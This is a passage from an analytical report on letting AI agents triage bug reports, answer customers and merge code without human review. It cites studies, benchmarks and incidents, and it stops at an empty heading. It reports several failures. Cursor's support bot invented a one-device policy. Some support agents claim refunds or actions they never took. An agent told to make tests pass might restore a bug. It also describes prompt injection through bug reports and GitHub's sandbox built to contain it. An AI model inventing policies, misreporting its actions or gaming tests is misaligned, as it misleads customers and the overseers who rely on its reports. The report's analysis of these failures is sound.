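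The developers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, combined an explanation with a right of appeal. They used to close reports automatically after two years without activity, and later after eighteen months, but lost some they should have kept. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes the agent they built instead. For each report, the agent searches for related fixes, tries to reproduce the bug on current versions if necessary, and looks for evidence against its own conclusion. This takes 30 minutes on average. It then gives a confidence score, but cannot close reports itself.

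Maintainers made the decisions after reading the agent's evidence. Between August 10 and September 4, 2026, the project closed 1,462 reports, including some outside this review. Of these, 543 were already fixed and 278 were duplicates. Anyone who had filed or commented on a report could reopen it within 14 days by replying with a reason, but only three reports were reopened.

Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right, and they probably were, since maintainers had checked them. But three in 1,462 is a minimum error rate. Some of the reports were years old, and the people who filed them may have ignored the notice or moved on to other software. For the most recent closures, the 14 days had not yet passed.

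The project has since begun to let agents close the clearest cases without a maintainer. If the first agent scores a report at 80 or higher, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open, and they close it only if both agree. Reports with lower scores stay open. The agents can close at most 25 reports a week, and reporters have two weeks to appeal, so only about 50 unreviewed closures can be open to appeal at once. This limits the damage from a fault that reporters notice within two weeks, but not from one they never notice.

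### Ten serious reports in a thousand

Suppose a project receives 1,000 bug reports, 10 of which describe security flaws, and asks a model to flag the security reports so that a person can read them first. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, 2026) measured two models on this task across five software projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 74% of the security reports and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. GPT-4.1 found 23% and wrongly flagged 5%.

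A confusion matrix sorts a model's answers by whether they were right and what the truth was. With those rates, rounded to whole reports, it would look like this:

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and flagged | 7 | 2 |
| Serious but missed | 3 | 8 |
| Ordinary but flagged | 178 | 50 |
| Ordinary and not flagged | 812 | 940 |
| Share of all answers correct | 81.9% | 94.2% |

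GPT-4.1 is more accurate overall but misses eight of the ten reports that matter. A program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate but miss all ten. A deployer that chooses a triage agent by overall accuracy could therefore end up with the worst option.

False alarms are cheap by comparison. At $3 per review, checking every report Gemini flags costs $555, compared with $156 for GPT-4.1. Spending the extra $399 finds five more serious reports, at about $80 each. If each review took an hour and cost $36, each additional serious report would cost about $960 to find, still far less than an exploited security flaw is likely to cost. Newer models should do better than these two, but serious reports are so rare that false alarms would probably still outnumber them. For example, a model that found nine of the ten serious reports and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others would raise about 20 false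 alarms.

The effect of Gemini's three missed reports depends on how the project handles the reports the model didn't flag. If they stay in the ordinary queue, a developer may recognise the danger when repairing the bug. If the project closes them, someone who later rereads a random 100 of the 815 unflagged reports has only about a one in three chance of finding any of the three, and the project may instead learn of the flaw from an attack.

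### GitHub's permission design

GitHub's Agentic Workflows system lets projects use agents to triage reports. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company designed the system on the assumption that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a sandbox with no passwords or keys, and it can read the project but not change it. To add a label or post a comment, it writes a request in a fixed format. After automatic checks, a separate job carries out the request, with permissions only for the actions the project has allowed. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* adds that projects can limit the number of each kind of action, and that the system logs everything.

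The Apache CloudStack project uses this design. Its configuration file allows the triage agent only to read the code and the bug reports. In an example on GitHub's overview page, six triage runs cost about $2.57 in total, or 43 cents each.

The design helps a lot to keep errors within the task. If someone hides a prompt injection in a bug report, the agent has no credentials to leak and can request only the actions on the list. Cline, a coding tool, gave its triage agent wider permissions, which made a malicious bug report far more dangerous. But restricted permissions don't prevent wrong decisions within the task. If a project allows the separate job to close reports, the job will close a valid report when the agent requests it. The log records the closure, but someone has to review the log to find the mistake.

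### AI-written reports and curl

curl used to pay rewards, or bounties, to people who reported security flaws. Language models made it easy to produce reports that looked convincing and were false. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, takes one apart in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it blamed did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging output was invented. By January 2026, fewer than 5% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions once arrived within sixteen hours.

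Stenberg had already tried to keep the false reports out. According to LWN, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped somewhat, but not enough. curl ended the bounty at the end of January.

The reports then improved, and by April about 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. It is hard to tell whether removing the money or better AI models contributed more, because both changes came at around the same time. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". But there were now too many of them, and in his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, he mentioned about ten new reports a day.

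Since October 26, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the team could quickly rate over 90% of past submissions below high severity, and that publishing such reports lets outsiders help assess them.

In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, after curl had asked for a scan (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). According to Stenberg's blog, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards. Its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described, so an agent that applied the fix without review would have made curl less safe.

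Liu and colleagues looked for the same trends in 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Where maintainers reached a decision, these reports were about as likely to be valid as others. The valid share was about 11 percentage points lower for reports of bugs that an AI had found by itself, and maintainers had not reached a clear verdict on 62% of those reports.

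A filter that rejected all AI-written reports would now discard many real bugs. It would have discarded some even at the worst point, when Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a press report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

A filter that judges the content is better, but it also loses good reports. Suppose a project gets 300 reports a month, of which 48 (16%) are real vulnerabilities. If the filter performed as well as GPT-5 did with past examples, it would remove about 217 of the other 252 reports and leave the team 78 to read. It would also reject about five real vulnerabilities. Many of the 217 would be ordinary bugs that are still worth fixing. These rates come from a different set of reports, so the true numbers could be quite different. Losing even one report can matter. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg explains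 that curl moved its October release forward by a few weeks because of a single report of a significant flaw.

It is therefore reasonable to let automatic filtering set the order in which a maintainer reads reports, but risky to let it discard reports unread. Filtering could also group duplicates, which Stenberg notes are increasing because many people run the same AI tools on the same code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a press report in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said duplicate AI reports had made the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable". If the software links apparent duplicates instead of deleting them, a maintainer can still notice when one describes a different flaw.

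A project can also ask for evidence that software can check, such as a short program that triggers the bug. Liu and colleagues found that reports had more than twice the odds of being valid when AI had helped reproduce the bug, while using AI to write the text made no clear difference. These programs can be wrong, and maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated ones, compared with 5.1% of others. But an agent can run them in a sandbox and send the result to the reporter, who may be able to correct a mistake. Some real flaws appear only on particular hardware or with unusual timing, so a failed run is a reason to ask for more information before closing the report.

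## Answering customers without a human check

A support agent's reply goes straight to a customer, who asked because they did not know the answer and so may be unable to tell if the reply is wrong. By contrast, when a triage agent mislabels a bug report, a developer may still correct the label before it does harm.

### How a support agent produces an answer

The company T-Tech runs an agent that answers questions about its referral programmes, in which customers can earn a bonus for bringing in a friend. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) explains how the agent works.

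Suppose a customer asks why a referral bonus has not arrived. The agent starts with the conversation so far, the date, an index of the company's help documents and the company's rules for answering. One rule forbids telling the invited friend what the inviter earns. The agent searches the documents for the bonus's conditions, then uses an account tool to look up the application and see whether it meets them. It drafts a reply, checks the draft against what it found and against the rules, and sends a final version. If the agent cannot answer, it can ask the customer a question or hand the chat to a human. In most support systems, a case closes when the customer says the problem is solved or stops writing.

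Some companies put more software around the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that checks at every turn whether the agent has enough context and has found the relevant rules, before it chooses what to do.

An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, but finding the right document was not the main difficulty in T-Tech's case. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct passages, the share of its answers with unsupported or rule-breaking statements fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. They give an invented example of the kind of mistake that remains. The agent reads the right document, which promises that the *status* of an application will change within 96 hours, and tells the customer in a normal-looking reply that the *bonus* will arrive within 96 hours.

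Agents also lack information that human workers have. The documents and records available to the agent did not fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in past replies by T-Tech's human workers. Many of those claims were true and came from customer records that only the workers could see, so the figure does not measure human error. An agent that learns by imitating such replies learns to state things it cannot check.

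### Giving information and taking action

The T-Tech agent's seven tools only read data, so a mistake can give someone false information but can't move money. Other support agents can issue refunds, cancel orders or change a delivery address.

A mistaken refund mostly costs the company money. It appears in the accounts, where an ordinary audit may find it, and the company can limit the loss in advance with a payment tool that rejects anything above $50. False information mostly harms the customer who acts on it. It is recorded only in the transcript, and no setting limits how much the customer can lose by relying on it. The company can't undo the harm either, because it doesn't know what the customer did next. Giving an agent read-only tools therefore protects the company more than its customers.

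Agents can also report actions they never took. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which the agent claims an action without a matching successful tool call. A customer who believes a refund is on its way stops asking for it and may miss the deadline for returning the goods. Software can catch many of these errors by comparing the reply with the log of tool calls.

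### What a resolution rate counts

Vendors usually market support agents by their resolution rate, the share of conversations that count as settled without a human. The software can't directly detect whether a customer's problem is solved, so vendors rely on signs such as silence. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the customer gives up in frustration or believes a wrong answer.

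Suppose 1,000 customers write in and the agent closes 800 of the conversations alone. It solves the problem in 560 of them. Another 120 customers give up or accept a wrong answer, and the remaining 120 come back the next day. If the agent closes 80% of those second conversations too, the company records 896 resolutions in 1,120 conversations. The resolution rate is still 80%, although the agent solved only 56% of the problems at the first attempt. A vendor that charges per resolution would also bill the company for 96 extra resolutions caused by the agent's earlier failures.

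Companies also use the terms "containment" and "deflection" for keeping customers away from human staff. CX Foundation (2026), writing about the payments company Klarna, warns that service gets worse when such measures become the goal. A company can instead count the customers who return with the same problem, but this misses those who give up. It is more reliable for people to read a random sample of conversations and judge whether the answers were right.

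### Tests of policy-following

The best-known test of support agents is tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. A second AI model plays a customer with a history, a personality and a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier time. The agent has to help the customer while following a written policy, using tools that read and change a database. Software then checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain the required information. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail version has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address, and 7 of its 15 tools can change the data.

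A company needs its agent to get the same request right every time, so tau-bench also measures consistency. The agent attempts each task several times, and pass^k is the chance that k attempts all succeed. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all of them:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

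The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts on a task has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 21%, for that task.

Two agents with the same pass^1 can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 75%, while an agent with a 75% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of only about 10%. The first agent looks far more dependable, and a company can learn which requests to keep away from it. Until then, every customer with one of those requests will get a wrong result. The second agent's errors are closer to independent, but nobody can predict them.

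A successor, tau²-bench, adds telecom support. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that only the customer can take some of the telecom steps, such as changing a phone setting, so the agent has to talk the customer through them. Some tasks require the agent to act and others to refuse.

Scores have risen quickly. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tau-bench tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of the telecom tasks in tau²-bench. That figure is a year old and newer models are stronger, so the best agents now have little trouble following a clear policy in a simulated conversation.

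However, the scores need careful interpretation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a program that did nothing scored 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones, because the correct outcome of many tasks is an unchanged database. Its pass^k was the same for every k because it behaved the same way on every attempt. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, tau-bench contained tasks with no solution or with more than one defensible answer, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores made some models look better than they were.

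Real support also involves tools that break and customers who leave out details. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested agents on such cases and found that an agent whose instructions changed as the conversation moved through a procedure followed the procedure better than one with fixed instructions.

Even a test built from a company's own conversations can mislead. T-Tech trained one version of its agent to write more like its human workers. That version beat another in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties, on how well replies matched the workers' standard answers. But with real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the other version closed 84.4%.

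### Evidence from live support

The most independent field evidence comes from the Taobao experiment, which four university researchers ran with a colleague at Alibaba. In August 2024 they randomly chose 302 of 647 support workers to supervise the agent, while the others handled every chat themselves. The agent took on 11,069 chats and finished 3,874 of them (35%) without anyone stepping in. Wang and colleagues matched these with similar chats handled entirely by humans. The agent's chats were 64.6% shorter, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem within seven days, but they rated the agent 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

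Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since it seemed to solve problems about as often as humans did. The comparison probably favours the agent somewhat, because it leaves out the chats in which a human had to take over. But the agent's model dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current ones.

T-Tech's trial is more recent, but all of its researchers work for the company. They randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to an older bot that followed fixed scripts, across about 35,000 conversations. Human assessors then judged samples of the replies without knowing which system had written them.

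| Measure | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer returned within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Assessors found at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The agent was clearly better than the bot it replaced, and the small difference in ratings could be due to chance. But 80.8% and 39.8% add up to more than 100%, so if both figures describe the same conversations, at least a fifth of them closed without a human and were followed by another contact within five days. Some of those customers may have had a new question, but the closure rate still overstates how many people got what they needed.

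Assessors checked 722 conversation segments for critical errors and found at least one in 0.7% of them. The true rate is probably between 0.3% and 1.6%, and T-Tech would have accepted anything below 5%. After the launch, reviewers found errors of any kind in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations. This was somewhat more than in the trial, although the mix of questions may have changed.

Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça (2026) work at the digital bank Nubank. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, they report that customers were nearly as satisfied with the bank's AI agent as with expert human staff on most types of request. Satisfaction is a weaker measure than T-Tech's expert review, because a customer can be happy with a wrong answer until it causes trouble.

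### The rule that Cursor's agent invented

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, were being logged out when they switched between computers. One of them, BrokenToasterOven, wrote to customer support. An AI agent called "Sam" replied, according to eWeek, that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

The user shared the answer on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many programmers work on several machines, so a one-device limit would have made the product much less useful to them. The New York Times, in a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, said the agent had told several customers about the supposed change. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes "a wave of cancellations", and eWeek says some users threatened to cancel, but neither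 gives a number.

Cursor corrected the bot three hours later, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that "We have no such policy" and blamed "a front-line AI support bot". He apologised, and the company looked into the logouts. eWeek traces them to a security update, while Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* mentions a bug in how the software managed login sessions, which may well be the same cause. The company fixed the problem, refunded the affected users and began labelling AI-written replies.

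The agent emailed the same wrong information about logins to several people, so the errors were not independent, though each looked small and the company could correct them with a single post. Customers discovered the errors quickly because Cursor's users are programmers who discuss their tools in public. Most companies can't count on that. A shop's customers, for example, would probably never have compared their emails.

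The invented rule also hid a real bug. Companies often learn about bugs from complaints to support, but the agent told customers that this one was intentional, so anyone who believed the explanation had no reason to report the problem again.

A human reviewer who knew the company's policies would probably have stopped this reply. A cheaper safeguard would be to block any policy statement that the agent can't trace to a company document, although that would not catch a misreading like the one in the 96-hour example. The label that Cursor added gives customers a reason to be more careful, but it does not make the answers more accurate.

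Cursor kept using AI for support. In December 2025, Truell said that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Customers have continued to complain. In a thread on the company's forum, *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, one user said they got an AI reply to a question about a missing model and then found the discussion locked. A staff member acknowledged that the quality of support responses was a recurring theme.

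### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a support agent built on OpenAI's technology. That February, it said the agent was handling two-thirds of its support chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that the average conversation took two minutes, down from eleven (Fortune, 2024). The agent may have had the easier questions, which would explain part of the difference in time.

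In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. According to Gizmodo, he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Many headlines treated this as the failure of the project. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski replied that the headlines were wrong and Klarna was giving AI more support work.

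Klarna's later figures support his account of how much work the agent does. In November 2025, the company said that the agent was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described a system in which AI answers the easy questions and human help is a "VIP experience", provided partly by workers Klarna recruits from its customers (CX Dive). He expects the company's total workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, without layoffs (Fortune, 2026).

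So Klarna brought back some human support while the agent's workload continued to grow. Klarna's staff-equivalent figures measure how much work the agent does, but not how often it is right. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality, but it dates from the first weeks of the project, before Siemiatkowski admitted that quality had suffered.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. It put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025, and in late July it confirmed that it would cut 45 jobs. According to ITPro, the bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But staff said in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

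In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. In a statement to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but did not say whether calls had gone up. Both sides could be partly right, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises for other reasons. If so, the bank wrongly assumed that staff had less work because the bot was answering calls.

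The bank has continued to cut jobs elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced about 300 redundancies, mostly in technology, and a programme to help staff move into other work, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*.

### What a wrong answer costs the customer

Most wrong answers waste a few minutes of a customer's time, but some do far more harm, as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount. CX Network also mentions a New York City chatbot that gave small businesses advice that violated city rules. An owner who followed it could have faced penalties, and the city would have had little reason to connect those penalties with the chatbot.

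T-Tech's error rates give a rough idea of how such losses add up. At those rates, an agent would make about 1,200 errors in 10,000 conversations, about 70 of them critical. Suppose an ordinary error costs the customer $5 in wasted time and a critical one costs $300. The 1,130 ordinary errors would then cost $5,650 and the 70 critical ones $21,000, so critical errors would cause almost 80% of the loss while making up fewer than 6% of the errors.

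Reviewing every reply would still be a poor solution, because at $3 each it would cost $30,000 to prevent part of a $26,650 loss. But if all the critical errors fell within 500 conversations that the company could identify in advance, such as those about deadlines or eligibility, reviewing only those would cost $1,500. Reviewers who caught 39% of the critical errors would prevent about $8,200 of loss.

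Defenders of unreviewed support point out that human workers also misread policies, give up on difficult customers and forget to issue refunds. In the Taobao data, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week, and humans had handled nearly all of them. T-Tech's scripted bot made more errors than the AI agent that replaced it. Unreviewed support should be compared with what a company would otherwise provide, and a small company may have no other support at two in the morning.

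Waiting also takes up customers' time. If the Taobao chats that the agent finished alone would otherwise have lasted an average amount of time, the agent saved each customer about five minutes. At $36 an hour, the rate used earlier for reviewers, that is worth $3 per chat, or $30,000 over 10,000 chats. On these assumptions, the time saved is worth more than the total cost of the errors in the T-Tech example, even before subtracting the cost of errors that humans would have made.

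This is a strong argument for letting agents answer routine questions, but it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Ten thousand customers each save $3, while 70 of them each lose $300. The time other customers save doesn't repay those 70, and some will never learn that the answer was wrong. Human errors can be just as expensive for the person affected, but a worker who misunderstands a rule misleads only their own customers, while an agent can mislead everyone who asks.

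## Merging AI-written code without a human check

A faulty code change can affect everyone who uses the program, while a wrong support reply misleads only the customer who receives it. But code has two protections that support replies lack. Most projects run automated tests on a pull request before anyone merges it, and each merge leaves an exact record of what changed, so a developer can find a fault and undo it. The case for merging an agent's routine changes unread depends on how well these protections work.

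### How often projects skip review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub projects that use coding agents. In mid-2025, these projects merged over half of their agents' pull requests with no recorded human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed near 14% throughout.

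Much of the fall came from projects that had not been reviewing any of their agent pull requests. Among projects with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review dropped from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The typical project reviewed almost all of its pull requests every month, whether a human or an agent had written them.

Projects that skip review do so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate stayed between 8% and 14% across all types. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to read by how risky each change seems.

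A project that merges changes because they pass the tests is relying on those tests being right, so leaving tests unread can let bugs through, even though a bad test can't itself crash the program for its users. Suppose an agent misunderstands how refunds should work and writes a billing function that ignores them. If it also writes the test for that function, the test will probably expect the wrong total and pass. When somebody later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass might restore the bug. A project with little time for review may do better to read the tests and leave some of the refactorings unread.

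### Why the studies disagree

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests, a much higher figure. Its definition of "no review" differs from Agarwal and colleagues' in several ways, as the table shows.

| What the study counted | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no human review, February 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 12% | about 14% |
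| Merged with no human review, project average over the whole period (Agarwal and colleagues) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| No review by a human or an AI, merged or not (Duma and colleagues) | 61.4% | not given |
| The same, only in projects with both kinds of pull request (Duma and colleagues) | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| No recorded human involvement, in the same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 69.9% | 69.2% |

The 61.4% includes pull requests that nobody merged, some of which may have been unwanted. The pull requests are from 2025, when Agarwal and colleagues also found high rates. The figure also counts pull requests as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved them without writing a comment.

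In one respect, though, human involvement was rarer than the 61.4% suggests. Other researchers have quoted that figure as the share without human review, but it leaves out another 23% of the pull requests, which had only AI reviewers. Duma and colleagues found no recorded human involvement in 84%. When humans did comment, 28% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error.

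It is more useful to compare pull requests within the same projects, where agents' were slightly more likely than humans' to get some kind of review and about equally likely to involve a human. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code therefore reflects the habits of the projects that use agents most, some of which may review little of anyone's code.

Researchers also have to decide whether the developer who runs an agent counts as a reviewer of its work. In an average project in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the person who started the agent was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests, and somebody else reviewed another 25.4%. If the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of its pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent counts only as a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the share of agent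 pull requests reviewed by someone else drops to 25.4%.

A developer who merges code written by their own agent can reasonably be seen either as an independent reviewer or as someone approving their own work. The developer did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants it finished. If those instructions rest on a misunderstanding, the developer is badly placed to notice. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the account that opened an agent's pull request also merged it 77.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for human pull requests. That account often belongs to the developer who ran the agent, so the person who decided to merge the code was the same person who had asked for it.

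It is harder to measure how closely code is reviewed than whether it is reviewed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined the history of 364 merged agent pull requests and found that a reviewer had asked for changes or edited the code in only 15.4%. In 79.1% there was no sign of either. Some of the untouched changes were probably fine, and the reviewers who stepped in mostly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work and commented less over time. That fits what psychologists know about automation complacency. It is compatible with the rise in review coverage if more pull requests get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

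The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. A longer wait may mean more careful reading or just a longer queue.

### Who pays for the review

Agents have made pull requests easy to produce without making them much easier to check. A company pays for both the writing and the checking, but in an open-source project, a stranger can generate a change in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out whether it is safe.

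In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that few would reject a pull request just because an AI wrote it. Respondents wanted a clear explanation, a limited scope, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and stay responsible for the code after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to do the submitter's share of the work. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of discussion than human-written code.

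Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. About three-quarters of the policies required human involvement, and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. These rules may account for some of the rise in review since 2025, though most projects don't have them.

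### What happens after the merge

If unreviewed merges caused a lot of trouble, developers would have to keep repairing them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for those repairs in popular open-source projects. They began with 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from humans in the same projects.

The researchers searched the 30 days after each merge for a bug fix that changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change all the time, such as changelogs. They found one for 22.9% of the agent merges with a full 30 days of data. A later fix to the same file does not always repair a fault that the earlier merge introduced. To identify the fixes that did, two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of merges and fixes by hand, agreeing on 45, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the rest. A later check found that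 90% of the fixes the model had identified did repair a fault from the earlier merge.

After this step, 4.5% of the agent merges had a verified fix, or about 4.1% after allowing for the model's mistakes. Half of the fixes came within a week.

Over a shorter period shared by both groups, 3.68% of agent merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds for agents could be only slightly higher or more than double.

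These rates are minimums. They leave out faults that developers fixed after more than 30 days, in a different file, or as part of a larger change, as well as faults that nobody had noticed.

The study compares agents with humans and does not isolate the merges that nobody reviewed. Its evidence on review is mixed. Across all projects, the agent merges that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments. Among merges in the same project, however, one with ten times as much review activity, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, which are also the most likely to contain faults. To separate the effect of review from that of difficulty, a project would have to choose at random which changes to review.

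The number of commits, or saved steps, in a pull request was a better warning sign. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A deployer that can review only some of its agents' changes could start with the pull requests that have the most commits.

The agents' merges date from December 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since then. Projects have also begun to review much more of what agents write, according to Agarwal and colleagues' data, which continue to February 2026. Better agents and more review should have lowered the share of merges that need fixing, but the total number of fixes may still have grown because agents now write many more changes.

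The 4.5% can also go into the break-even rule from earlier in this report. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to review a change and catches 39% of the faults, as participants did in the experiment with hidden defects. Each review then costs $15 and has about a 1.8% chance of catching a fault, so it pays only if the average fault costs more than about $855. A fault that takes a developer an hour or two to repair costs far less. On these numbers, a project is right to skip review of routine changes if it counts only its own repair time. But if faults could lose users' data or stop users from working, the project should include those losses too, and they can easily exceed $855.

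Reviewing a change also teaches a developer how that part of the program works. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent and 27.4% from humans. This saves people work as long as the agent can fix the code. But if an agent writes code and repairs it several times without anyone reading it, nobody on the team will understand that code when the agent fails to fix it.

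### Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

Many projects already use AI tools that read a pull request and comment on possible faults. Companies that sell these tools have suggested the tools can do most of the reviewing. According to one industry report, 80% of pull requests received no human comments once an AI reviewer was in use.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 68.4% of the agent pull requests that only humans had commented on and 45.2% of those that only AI tools had commented on. Of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, 60% had comments that were mostly noise, meaning that fewer than a third of the comments raised an issue such as a crash, a security flaw or a performance problem.

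Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI reviewers should assist humans rather than replace them. The merge rates only weakly support this, because a low rate could also mean that a strict reviewer stopped bad code. More likely, nobody on the project cared about many of these pull requests, which would explain why no human commented on them or merged them. The researchers also identified useful comments partly by searching for keywords, which would miss helpful comments that used different words.

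The finding about noise is more informative, because developers stop reading comments from a tool that is usually wrong. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. These studies use data from 2025 or earlier, though, and current models are much better at finding faults in code, as curl's experience with AI-assisted bug reports suggests.

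An AI reviewer could also match a human one without being very good. If people catch 39% of hidden defects, a tool that caught 60% would be an improvement, and it would not become less careful as it reviewed more changes.

The remaining 40% would still be a problem because the tool would tend to miss the same kinds of fault each time. When a project has several human reviewers, one may notice what another overlooked. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may share the misunderstanding that produced the fault, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that using another company's model would only partly solve this. The AI reviewer is also given the code and the task description, but usually not the conversation in which a customer explained what they wanted.

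AI review is therefore a reasonable replacement for human review when a developer would otherwise approve everything and the faults the AI misses would do little harm. For other changes, it is more useful as a first pass to deal with obvious faults, so that a human can focus on whether the change should be made and what else it might affect.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

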